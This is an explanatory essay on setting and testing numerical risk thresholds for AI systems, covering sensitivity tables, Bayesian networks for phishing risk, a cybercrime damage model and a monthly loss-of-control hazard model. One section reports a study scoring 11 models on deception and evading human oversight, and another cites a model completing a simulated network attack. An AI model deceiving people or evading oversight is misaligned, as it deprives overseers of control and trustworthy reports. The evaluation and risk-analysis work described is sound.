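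RoMA takes an image that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, with added glare, scratches or electronic noise. For each copy, it records how much confidence the system gives to the most plausible wrong answer. If those scores follow a bell curve, or can be converted to one, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, including cases too rare to appear in the sample. The second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. It doesn't need access to the system's internal workings, so a regulator could rerun it after an update.

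The proposal uses aviation's limit of 1 in a billion per hour as its target and notes that developers can calculate the required sample size in advance, but it doesn't give the number. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the formula it names for the margin, a margin of 1 in a billion at 99% confidence would require about 2.3 billion billion images. Testing a million images a second would take roughly 73,000 years. The tools also measure failures per image, while the limit is per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so if one misread image could cause a crash, the limit per image would have to be far stricter.

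A margin of 1 in 1,000 is much more realistic, requiring about 2.3 million images. Levy and Perl also report that RoMA came within 1% of exact calculations on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, in under 16 minutes. That accuracy is impressive for measuring common errors, but it can't confirm an error rate of 1 in a billion.

The method could therefore certify that a narrow system rarely fails under specified, random disturbances. It doesn't cover attackers or conditions outside the certified range. When testers introduce typing errors, language models' scores often don't fit the bell curve, and the formal guarantee no longer holds. Such a certificate would suit the braking system much better than a chatbot that might help someone start an epidemic.

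### When the calculation may be wrong

If testing can't reach a very low rate, engineers calculate it from a model. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the result is only the probability of a catastrophe if the calculation is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

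In the paper's example, the reported risk of a catastrophe is 1 in a billion. The argument behind that figure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds a risk of 1 in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the reported risk.

The next table applies the formula to a hypothetical AI company whose risk model has a 1 in 100 chance of being seriously wrong. If the model is seriously wrong, the annual risk is 1 in 1,000.

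| Annual risk the company calculates | Annual risk after allowing for error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 9,200 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 100,000 |

Better safeguards might cut the calculated risk from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion, but the total risk would hardly change. To meet a limit of 1 in a million, the company would have to make its argument more reliable or show that the danger would be small even if the argument were flawed.

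Serious flaws in scientific work are common enough to matter when the calculated risk is very small. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also examine a safety study for an American particle collider, which put the chance of destroying the Earth below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The study's argument had about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

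That study did have a flaw. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. Two researchers noticed the flaw only after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, below 1 in a trillion a year, so the study's reassuring conclusion still held despite the flawed argument.

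An error in the argument behind a moderate estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower, but when a calculation gives 1 in a billion, almost any other answer is higher. A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows the risk if the argument is flawed. In the table, changing that figure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 would lower the bottom row to about 1 in 10 million. The formula includes this figure, which the original calculation left out, but someone still has to judge what it should be.

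Independent arguments make a safety claim more reliable. If two arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations and appointing a team to attack the conclusion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies their argument to law. It describes a physicist who spoke of a collider risk below 10^−40, which is far smaller than the chance of an arithmetic error.

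### Whether an unverifiable limit is worth having

Some engineers would rather not state a number that nobody can check. Ladkin (2005) concludes that engineers should give up claims of ultra-low failure rates that they can't demonstrate. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) thought that combining testing with other evidence would help, but not enough to support such claims for complex software.

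AI risk models have a worse form of the same weakness. Jackson and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of 22 experts, note that nobody can check a model of catastrophes against catastrophes that haven't happened. Detailed models may therefore give a false sense of accuracy. Many are also better read as lower bounds on risk, because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. Showing compliance with a limit requires an upper bound. If a company modelled three kinds of cyberattack and found a total risk of 1 in 20,000, the risk from a fourth kind would still be unknown.

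Defenders of numerical limits answer that someone has to make the decision anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials behind them when they warned against launching. NASA still had to choose between launching and waiting. Leaving out the number doesn't remove the uncertainty, and it makes the reasoning harder to criticise. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) adds that engineers can quantify reliability in some cases, though probably not all. Where they can, a company that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

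A company can also use cautious bounds in place of best guesses. The figures below are hypothetical.

| | Best estimate | Cautious bound | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attackers in a year | 2 | 10 | Expert judgement |
| Chance that an attacker defeats the safeguards | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 300 | 900 clean red-team campaigns |
| Chance that the AI's help then leads to an epidemic | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | Expert judgement, informed by laboratory trials |
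| Annual chance of an epidemic | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 3,000 | All three multiplied |

Under a limit of 1 in 10,000, the company passes if its best estimates are used and fails if its cautious ones are. Multiplying the three cautious bounds may be stricter than necessary, since the three worst cases are unlikely to occur together. The two rows based on judgment account for a factor of 50 in the gap between the two totals, and the tested row for a factor of only about 3, so better evidence about attackers would reduce the uncertainty more than further red-teaming.

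Experts can supply the judged rows through structured elicitation, in which a facilitator asks them the same precise questions and combines their answers. Jackson and colleagues consider this workable but slow, expensive and open to bias, and few people know both the field and AI well. Some researchers use language models to simulate the experts, which is cheaper but relies on AI to judge the danger from AI. The workshop also favoured comparing several risk models and using assessors who don't sell other services to the company they audit.

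These methods make a judgement better and easier to challenge, but they don't verify it. The burden of proof therefore matters as much as the limit. Requiring developers to prove that the annual risk of catastrophe is below 1 in a million would amount to a ban, because no frontier model could pass. If regulators instead had to prove that the risk is higher, they could hardly ever block a model. A workable rule would require the developer to make a case that independent assessors find convincing on cautious assumptions, with a published range instead of a single figure.

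### Testing, modelling and judgement

The boundaries in this table are approximate. They depend on how cheaply a company can run and grade its tests.

| Claim | What can support it |
|---|---|
| A failure rate of 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 per trial | Testing, with about 300 to 30,000 clean trials |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 per trial | Very large automated tests of narrow tasks; otherwise modelling from smaller tests |
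| Below 1 in 1,000,000 per trial | Mostly modelling, with the chance of an error in the model often larger than the calculated rate |
| The annual chance of a global catastrophe from AI, at any level | Judgement, informed by models and by tests of particular steps |

The last row differs from the others because each year provides only one trial. After one year without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the annual risk, at 95% confidence, is still 95%. Even if the risk stayed constant, lowering that bound to 1 in 100 would take about 300 years without a catastrophe. A regulator could still set a pass-or-fail limit on how often safeguards miss dangerous requests, since a company can test that. It could leave the limit on total annual risk to a panel of assessors who publish their reasons.

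## How a sensitivity table across thresholds works

A panel of assessors can publish an estimate of total annual risk, but without an agreed threshold it can't say whether that risk is acceptable. Most assessments avoid the problem by using one organisation's own limit. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of an AI system with a risk score of 0.18, which its owner considers acceptable because the owner's threshold is 0.25. A more cautious organisation with a threshold of 0.15 would reject the same system.

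A sensitivity table shows a model's result for several values of an input, here the acceptability threshold. The assessor compares one risk estimate with a range of thresholds and reports whether the risk is acceptable under each. Each jurisdiction can then read the row for its own threshold, so the assessor doesn't have to choose one for everyone.

### A worked table

Suppose a hypothetical AI system controls chemical plants, and the harm is an accident that kills at least 50 people. The best estimate is that each deployment has a 2 in 10 million chance of causing such an accident in a year, but this estimate could be ten times too high or too low. The thresholds limit the annual chance of at least one such accident across all deployments in a country.

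The assessor first converts the risk of one deployment into the cumulative annual risk, assuming that deployments fail independently.

| Deployments | Low estimate | Best estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 | about 1 in 5.5 |

The assessor then compares each range with each threshold. The deployments are acceptable across the whole range if even the high estimate is within the threshold, and unacceptable if even the low estimate exceeds it. Otherwise, the verdict depends on which estimate in the range is used.

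| Highest acceptable annual risk | 1,000 deployments | 10,000 deployments | 100,000 deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Acceptable | Depends on the estimate | Depends on the estimate |
| 1 in 1,000 | Depends on the estimate | Depends on the estimate | Unacceptable |
| 1 in 10,000 | Depends on the estimate | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

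For example, 1,000 deployments have a cumulative risk between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500. That whole range is acceptable under a threshold of 1 in 100 and unacceptable under a threshold of 1 in 1,000,000. The other two thresholds fall inside the range, so whether the risk is acceptable depends on the estimate. Of the table's twelve cells, one is acceptable throughout its range, six are unacceptable throughout, and five depend on the estimate.

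These verdicts also depend on the plants failing independently. If all the plants shared one model and failed together, the best estimate would be 2 in 10 million in every column and no cell would be unacceptable throughout, although a country would presumably want a much stricter threshold for so large a disaster. A table therefore has to specify the harm, how far failures overlap, and the thresholds. The rows could also limit expected harm, the measure that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* prefers for misuse.

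### Break-even thresholds

The break-even threshold equals the cumulative risk. A country would accept the deployments if its own threshold were looser than this and reject them if it were stricter. The best estimate of the break-even threshold is 1 in 5,000 for 1,000 deployments, 1 in 500 for 10,000 and 1 in 50 for 100,000. The estimate is uncertain, so the value for 1,000 deployments could be anywhere from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500. The ranges in the other two columns are proportionally about as wide.

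British officials call the same idea a switching value. Designing Buildings Wiki's *Switching value* quotes the 2018 edition of the Green Book, the government's manual for appraising public projects, which defines it as the value an input would need to take for a project to lose its recommendation to another option or be refused funding. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* covers switching values and sensitivity analysis in separate chapters, and the two answer different questions. A country with a threshold of 1 in 3,000 has no row in the table above, but it can see from the break-even values that it would accept 1,000 deployments and reject 10,000, if the best estimate is right.

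An assessor can also fix the threshold and find the break-even number of deployments. On the best estimate, a limit of 1 in 100 would allow about 50,000 deployments, 1 in 1,000 would allow 5,000, 1 in 10,000 would allow 500, and 1 in 1,000,000 would allow five. The break-even number is often more useful to a regulator than a yes or no, because the regulator can license plants up to that number.

Some assessors publish how far a threshold could move before the verdict changed. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) does this for a bank deciding which jobs to automate. Its method scores each job from 0 to 1 on four kinds of risk, such as the loss of expertise that is hard to write down, and rules out full automation if any score reaches 0.70. Senior reviews of system design score 0.80 for lost expertise, so the threshold could rise by about 14%, to 0.80,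 before the verdict changed. The paper calls such decisions robust. That label is reasonable if sensible thresholds differ by a few percent, but the proposed acceptability thresholds for AI differ by factors of thousands. The break-even value, here 0.80, is more informative than the label because readers can compare it with their own threshold.

### Reading the table

A country finds its entry in the row for its threshold and the column for the number of plants that endanger its residents. For chemical accidents, those are mostly the plants inside its borders, but for a harm that crosses borders, such as an epidemic, it would have to count deployments worldwide.

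Suppose two neighboring countries set different thresholds for annual risk, one at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 1,000,000. Both would reject 100,000 deployments, even on the low estimate, so they could agree to forbid deployment on that scale without settling whose threshold is right.

They might still disagree about 1,000 deployments. The stricter country would reject them on any estimate in the range, while the other would accept them on the best estimate. A third country with a limit of 1 in 100 would accept them even on the high estimate. Arguing about which estimate in the range is right would not help the strictest and most lenient countries agree, because they disagree entirely about how much risk people should have to accept.

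### What evidence can change

The estimate and the threshold are both uncertain, but evidence can reduce only the uncertainty in the estimate. If better engineering studies narrowed the estimated risk of each deployment to between 1.5 and 3 in 10 million, the five cells that depended on the estimate would be settled, two as acceptable and three as unacceptable. The verdicts would still change from row to row.

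However, evidence can make a disagreement about thresholds irrelevant. If a safer design reduced the risk of each deployment to less than 1 in a billion, 1,000 deployments would be acceptable in all four rows. Engineers would struggle to prove from experience that the risk is this low. Even showing with 95% confidence that it is below the original best estimate would take about 15 million deployment-years without an accident, or 150 years with 100,000 plants.

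An assessor can also replace "depends on the estimate" with a probability. Suppose the tenfold range either way is a 90% interval, and the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve. For 10,000 deployments, the true risk then has about a 13% chance of exceeding 1 in 100 and about a 69% chance of exceeding 1 in 1,000. Both cells had the same label in the original table, though a regulator would probably treat them differently.

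The regulator also has to make a value judgement about how confident it must be that the risk is within the limit. A regulator that requires 95% confidence would reject the 13% case, while one that requires only 80% would accept it. The assessor should therefore publish the probabilities, because a verdict alone would hide the required level of confidence.

Averaging the thresholds instead of choosing one still requires a value judgement, because the result depends on which average is used. The ordinary mean of the four rows is about 1 in 360, mostly because of the loosest row. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about 1 in 5,600. On the best estimate, 10,000 deployments pass if the threshold is the ordinary mean and fail if it is the geometric mean.

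### How the choice of rows can mislead

An author can make a system look safer or more dangerous by choosing different rows. Replacing the limit of 1 in 1,000,000 in the worked table with 1 in 10 would raise the number of acceptable cells from one to three and reduce the number of unacceptable cells from six to three, although the system would be the same. The share of cells in which a system fails therefore doesn't measure how safe it is.

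The best remedy is to cite a source for every row. Ziosi and colleagues explain that setting criteria for acceptable risk includes defining both the amount of risk and the basis for the judgement. The rows in the worked table are only round numbers, but a real table for chemical plants could start from existing limits on accidents that kill at least 100 people. These limits run from 1 in 10,000 a year per site in Britain to 1 in 10 million in the Netherlands, and the assessor would adjust them for the number of sites.

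The source for a row also has to describe a limit on risk, not just give a figure in the same units. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, for instance, assumes a 1% probability of catastrophic risk when it calculates how much less to count future benefits. That figure doesn't support a row of 1 in 100, because it is an assumption about how likely a catastrophe is and doesn't imply that the government finds the risk acceptable.

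Readers may also take a middle row as the author's recommendation because it looks like a compromise. Adding a fifth row of 1 in 10 to the worked table would make 1 in 1,000 the middle row, while adding 1 in 10 million instead would make 1 in 10,000 the middle row. Stating the break-even values before the table would help, since they don't depend on which rows the author includes.

An illustrative row can also become an unofficial standard if enough people cite it. The British government has had a similar problem with benefit-cost ratios. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) found that decision-makers still relied on them too heavily. The Treasury promised to make clear that the Green Book doesn't endorse arbitrary cut-offs, and that a ratio below one doesn't automatically mean poor value for money. A legal limit on risk has to be firmer than a benefit-cost ratio, but it should become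 a limit because a legislature or regulator adopted it, not because it appeared in a table.

The table can also mislead because every threshold gets one row, whether it is the law in 20 countries or the opinion of one blogger. Naming the governments or authors who support each threshold would show the difference. Whoever makes the table could also leave out thresholds that nobody defends, but should say so, because omitting an unpopular threshold can change the reader's impression as much as adding one.

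The most serious objection is that a table lets its author avoid defending any threshold. For an independent analyst, this is mostly a virtue, because she has no authority to choose for a country, and she can still argue that some rows are indefensible. But a company that publishes a table and then releases its product has accepted a particular risk. If it installs 10,000 of the controllers while believing the best estimate, that risk is 1 in 500 per year. The company should mark its own row and explain why people near the plants should accept that risk.

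The author should also fix the rows before calculating the risk, for the same reason that a company should fix a single threshold in advance. British transport appraisal provides a precedent for fixing an alternative value judgement beforehand. According to *Forthcoming change*, a notice about transport guidance, analysts whose projects have effects beyond 50 years should first use the standard discount rates. They should then repeat the calculation without "pure time preference", which gives future wellbeing less weight just because it is in the future. The government publishes the alternative rates in a data book, so analysts can't pick whichever rate makes their project look best.

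Some thresholds will still need to change. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues propose recording every change with a version number, a date and the signature of whoever approved it. They want to prevent "outcome-shopping", in which an organisation adjusts its thresholds until it gets the verdict it wanted. Outsiders would then know whom to question about a change, though a signed change could still be unreasonable.

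A government may consider a range of values and then settle on one. HM Treasury, for example, lists estimates from 1.0 to 1.5 for the curvature of utility and adopts 1.0. This curvature had a large effect on the acceptable extinction risk in Jones's model, so a value that a government chose for appraising roads and hospitals may be a poor default for deciding whether to risk everyone's life.

### Bayesian networks for cyber risk

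In their paper on cyber threats, Jackson and colleagues also decline to propose a single threshold, but they concentrate on improving the estimate. They recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables that affect one another. Each variable, or node, has several possible states, each with a probability. An arrow from one node to another means the state of the first changes the probabilities of the second.

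The main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to steal passwords or money. In a simplified network with invented numbers, one starting node might be a 50% chance that an AI model writes messages as well as an expert, and another an 80% chance that the target company has a strong email filter. The two are independent, and together they determine the chance that an employee opens a malicious message.

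| | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level message | 5% | 40% |
| Ordinary message | 1% | 10% |

Weighting the four cells by their probabilities gives an overall chance of 7.4%. If a test shows that the model writes expert-level messages, the chance rises to 12%. We can also use the network to reason from an outcome back to its cause. If an employee opens a malicious message, the probability that the company's filter is weak rises from 20% to about 68%.

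Analysts can also vary the starting nodes to find out which matters most. Raising the chance of a strong filter from 80% to 90%, for example, would reduce the original 7.4% to 5.2%. Jackson and colleagues suggest using this kind of sensitivity analysis to set intermediate limits on particular variables, so that developers notice a growing danger before it becomes intolerable.

Experiments could supply some of the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which automated, personalised phishing messages had a click-through rate of 54%, about the same as messages written by human experts, compared with 12% for conventional ones. In the same study, an AI model detected about 97% of phishing messages without flagging any legitimate ones, so a network can include both the attack and the defence.

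Jackson and colleagues acknowledge practical problems with the approach. No standard method exists for turning an AI system's test results into the probabilities a network needs. Nodes that allow only success or failure leave out partial successes, and security companies may exaggerate threats in industry reports to sell their products. The phishing network in the paper is only an illustration, so it doesn't show how accurate such a network would be in practice.

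Jackson and colleagues suggest that the network's final node could have states such as "Low", "Medium", "High" and "Intolerable". Even if the network were perfect, someone would have to decide where "Intolerable" begins, which they call "a societal, not statistical, challenge". In the simplified example, the test result moves the company into that state if it begins at 10% but not if it begins at 15%. The network is therefore best used to produce the estimate for a sensitivity table, with the thresholds in the rows.

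### Moving the cut-off in a behavioural test

Researchers sometimes vary a threshold to check whether their conclusions depend on it. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) does this for a test of behaviours such as deception and evading human oversight. The researchers gave 11 AI models 1,052 fictional scenarios and had another model check each response and the reasoning behind it against a list of warning signs. The score for a scenario is the weighted share of those signs that appeared. If the score exceeds a threshold, normally 0.3, the scenario counts as a detection.

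This cut-off is the number of warning signs a response must show before the researchers count it as risky behaviour, not an annual probability of harm. The detection rate is a share of test scenarios, not of real uses. But as with an annual risk threshold, we can ask which conclusions still hold when the cut-off changes.

Kumarage and colleagues moved the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.5 and found that the order of the models hardly changed. The correlation between the models' rankings at any two cut-offs was above 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the detection rates changed a great deal, as the results for three of the models show.

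| Cut-off | GLM-5 | GLM-4.7 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.2% | 89.6% | 87.4% |
| 0.3 | 14.5% | 70.5% | 72.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 51.3% | 49.7% |

GLM-5 had the lowest detection rate of all 11 models at every cut-off, so a buyer who only wanted the model with the fewest detections wouldn't need to choose a cut-off. The paper's figures show a slightly higher rate for GLM-4.7 than for Qwen3-235B at 0.1 and 0.5, although the paper says Qwen3-235B had the highest rate at every cut-off. The order of models with similar rates can therefore change with the cut-off, even when the overall order is stable.

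The size of the gap varies much more with the cut-off. GLM-4.7's detection rate is about twice GLM-5's at a cut-off of 0.1, five times at 0.3 and 18 times at 0.5. A company could truthfully advertise any of those ratios, so it should have to state the cut-off it used.

A regulator who had to approve or reject each model would have a harder problem. If the rule allowed detections in at most 10% of scenarios, GLM-5 would fail at cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.3 and pass at 0.5. No natural gap in the scores separates safe models from unsafe ones, and Kumarage and colleagues conclude that choosing a cut-off is inherently a normative judgement. They recommend looking at several cut-offs for high-stakes decisions.

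## Two risk models whose conclusions depend on the threshold

Kumarage and colleagues moved a cut-off on test scores, and a regulator can do the same with a limit on harm. Two papers from 2026 each concentrate on one main limit, so we can change that limit and see which conclusions still hold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates how much damage criminals would do each year with help from a capable AI model. Gan calculates how long AI companies would need to make their systems safe enough to stay under a monthly limit on catastrophic risk.

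### The damage AI adds to cybercrime

For each type of attack, the cyber model multiplies the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the average damage per success. The harm from AI is the total with AI minus the total without it.

For password phishing, the researchers assume that without AI there are 80 million serious attempts a year, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. They assume that AI lets criminals make an extra 16 million attempts, of which 12% succeed, adding $19.2 billion. They repeat the calculation for ten types of attack, assuming that anyone can use the AI through a public service.

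| Attackers | Annual damage without AI | Damage AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skill criminals, such as password thieves | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Organised fraudsters and gangs that extort small businesses | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Groups that break into large companies | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Elite hackers and states | $90 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

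The $500 billion total comes from a separate estimate of global cybercrime, which used surveys of victims in Britain and the United States and data on security spending. Its 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researchers themselves chose how to divide the $500 billion among the ten types of attack, how many attempts AI would add, and most of the success rates. They call these inputs "author-calibrated priors", meaning their own starting guesses, and warn against using them to decide on a release without independent validation.

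One success rate does come from a test. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, so the risk model uses a 60% success rate for AI-assisted attacks on large companies. The test did not use a real network, however, and when the researchers instead multiplied the chances of getting through each stage of such an attack, they got 8.4%. They do not resolve the discrepancy. Using 8.4% would lower the total from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion.

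The total falls so little because most of it comes from phishing and fraud. According to the paper, even an AI model that never completed the simulated attack would add $49.9 billion. The estimate therefore depends much less on AI's measured ability than on guesses about how many more frauds criminals would attempt.

Some of those guesses may be too low. The calculation applies the higher success rate only to the attempts that AI adds, so criminals who were already phishing get no better at it. If they also succeeded 12% of the time, the damage from AI-assisted phishing would be $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion.

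### Limits from $500 million to $100 billion

To calculate how strict the safeguards must be, the researchers divide the limit on added harm by $67.9 billion. With a limit of $1 billion a year, about 1.5% of the exposure that comes with public access could remain, so the company would have to remove the other 98.5%. With a limit of $500 million, only 0.74% could remain.

The same division gives 14.7% for a limit of $10 billion. For $100 billion it gives 147%, so on the central estimate the company wouldn't need any safeguards beyond those of ordinary public access.

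The next table applies all four limits to four ways of releasing the model. The first row gives the paper's estimates, and each range covers the whole confidence interval for global cybercrime. As in the table for chemical plants, a verdict of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" holds across the whole range.

| Limit on added harm per year | Published weights | Public access | Public access with stronger filters | Vetted customers only |
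|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimated added harm* | *$27–272 billion* | *$14–136 billion* | *$8–79 billion* | *$0.06–0.63 billion* |
| $500 million | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Depends on the estimate |
| $1 billion | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
| $10 billion | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Depends on the estimate | Acceptable |
| $100 billion | Depends on the estimate | Depends on the estimate | Acceptable | Acceptable |

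A government with a limit of $1 billion or $10 billion would reject public access, but one with a limit of $100 billion might approve it.

The conclusion that public access adds more than $1 billion a year in harm holds for every baseline between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Even if the baseline were only the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2024, which is certainly an undercount, the added harm would be about $2.3 billion.

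The result also holds if AI helps defenders. The main estimate leaves out this help, although the same systems that write malicious code can also find flaws and filter out phishing messages. The researchers tested a case in which better defences cancel part of the damage from the two least sophisticated groups of attackers, against whom they think defensive AI is most mature.

| Share of the damage from less sophisticated attackers that defenders prevent | Total added harm |
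|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| All | $18.25 billion |

However, the researchers changed only one assumption at a time, which makes the $1 billion result look more secure than it is. If defenders prevented all the less sophisticated attacks, the baseline were $100 billion, and attacks on large companies succeeded 8.4% of the time, public access would add only about $550 million a year. All three assumptions are favourable to AI, and it would be surprising if they were all correct.

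The finding that restricting access to vetted customers would keep added harm below the $1 billion limit is much weaker. The central estimate is $320 million, but it depends on guesses about how well vetting works. For example, the researchers assume that vetting would leave groups that attack large companies with 0.9% of the exposure they would have under public access. If it left them with 5%, the total would be about $1.05 billion, and vetted access would also exceed the limit.

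An auditor could settle this by measuring how often people pass identity checks with false documents, how often they get around the monitoring, and how easily thieves could steal accounts or the model itself. Until then, the paper treats its 1.5% as a target for auditors to check and doesn't claim that any existing access scheme meets it.

### One incident or a year's total

The $1 billion limit comes from the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, which counts property damage from a single incident. The $67.9 billion is a total for the year, and most of it comes from thefts and frauds that are each far too small to meet that definition. AI could therefore add $67.9 billion of damage without causing a catastrophe under California law. The figures also cover different losses, because the global cybercrime estimate includes spending on security. The paper acknowledges both problems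 and uses $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

For a fair comparison, we need the annual chance of a single incident that does more than $1 billion of damage. The paper doesn't calculate this, but we can estimate it roughly from its inputs. Only two types of attack do that much damage on average: disrupting critical infrastructure ($3 billion per success) and compromising systems across a whole country ($10 billion). With public access, AI would add about 0.0026 successful attacks of these types a year, or about one every 380 years.

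That is probably too low, because it treats every attack of the same type as equally damaging. AI also adds 0.35 successful attacks a year on software suppliers, each doing an average of $500 million in damage. If a tenth of those did more than $1 billion in damage, AI would cause such an incident about once every 27 years.

The same inputs put public access at 68 times an annual limit of $1 billion, and the chance of the kind of incident California's SB 53 addresses at roughly 1 in 380 to 1 in 27 a year. A regulator who did this calculation would still need a probability threshold, because SB 53 doesn't give one.

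The choice of measure also affects how effective a safeguard looks. In the model, vetting customers removes 99.5% of the expected damage from AI but only 91% of the damage from states, whose hackers can pose as legitimate customers. A regulator who cares mostly about the largest attacks should value vetting less than one who cares about the yearly total.

### A monthly limit on losing control

Gan's paper starts from a limit on risk instead of an amount of damage. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested that outside assessors could estimate the risk from each frontier company and that the government could then use their estimates to regulate, for example by capping existential risk at 1% a month, as described earlier.

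The group thinks a well-run version of this would be the ideal way to slow AI development, because companies could go faster whenever they had good evidence of safety. A company would also have a reason to use a less efficient method if it was safer. But the group warns that the assessments would be subjective, which would make the system vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. The group offers 1% only as an example.

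At 1% a month, one company's risk comes to about 11% over a year. If five companies each ran that risk independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the year would be 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. If the same event would cause a catastrophe at all five, the combined risk could be as low as 11%.

Gan studies a similar ceiling in a model of the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Catastrophe here means a permanent loss of human control. The model starts from the 18-month scenario described earlier, which has a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project.

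The model has two sources of danger. State hazard comes from operating an AI system of a given ability, and it accumulates for as long as the system runs. Step hazard comes from training a stronger system whose behaviour nobody yet knows, and it accumulates with each gain in ability. During a pause in development, step hazard stops accumulating but state hazard does not. If a company develops the same abilities more slowly, step hazard adds up to the same total, while state hazard has more time to accumulate. Slowing down therefore reduces the risk only if people use the time to make the systems safer, or if it lets them pass through the most dangerous stages more quickly later.

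The ceiling in the model is a total hazard of 0.0492 a month. Split among three companies, that is about 1.6% each, somewhat looser than the AI Futures Project's example. Gan assumes that the leading country can delay for 12 months before a rival catches up, and he sets the ceiling at the level that would use up all 12 months, not at the level of risk people would accept.

### How much time a stricter ceiling needs

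Without any safety research during this period, the final AI system would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which means about a 94% chance of catastrophe within one month. This hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times.

In the model, safety research reduces all later hazards by 8.3% a month when companies devote the usual 5% of their computing power to it. If they devoted all of it, the hazard would fall by about 21% a month, halving every 2.9 months, so the 57-fold reduction would take at least 17.2 months. Companies have 30 months, because development takes 18 months at full speed and they are permitted to delay it by 12.

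The minimum time for any other ceiling follows from the same formula:

minimum months = 2.9 × log₂(2.82 / ceiling)

The 17 months in the first row of the table is Gan's result. The other times are calculated from his formula, and the last column assumes that safety research is half as productive as he estimates.

| Total hazard allowed per month | Share of each of three companies | Reduction needed | Minimum time | Minimum time if research is half as productive |
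|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0492 | 1.6% | 57-fold | 17 months | 34 months |
| 0.00492 (10 times stricter) | 0.16% | 570-fold | 27 months | 54 months |
| 0.000492 (100 times stricter) | 0.016% | 5,700-fold | 37 months | 73 months |

A ceiling 100 times stricter is impossible to meet within 30 months. Companies would also exceed it on the first day, because their starting system already has a hazard of 0.00235 a month, nearly five times that ceiling.

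A ceiling ten times stricter passes the test, but passing doesn't guarantee that it is achievable. The minimum time assumes that companies spend all their computing power on safety throughout, which would leave none for developing the AI, and it ignores step hazard. So in the model, a ceiling that needs more than 30 months is out of reach, but one that needs 27 may be too.

Gan also describes a policy that can meet his original ceiling, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as he estimates. For the first 12 months, companies stop development and put all their computing power into safety research. They then develop AI on the original schedule, a year late. Because their computing power has quadrupled by then, matching the original pace takes only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. Customers would get no service until month 30, and over five years they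 would get 13% less value from the services than they otherwise would.

This policy narrowly fails to meet the ceiling of 0.00492. The hazard at the end of development would be about 0.0060 a month, roughly a fifth too high. Safety research would have to be about 3% more productive to bring it down to the ceiling. Another policy might succeed, so the model doesn't show whether anyone could meet the tenfold stricter ceiling.

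The break-even ceiling, at which the minimum time is exactly 30 months, is about 0.24% a month, or 0.08% for each of three companies. A stricter ceiling would require a longer delay, more productive safety research or a less dangerous system.

### The same ceiling with 2% or 64.5% total risk

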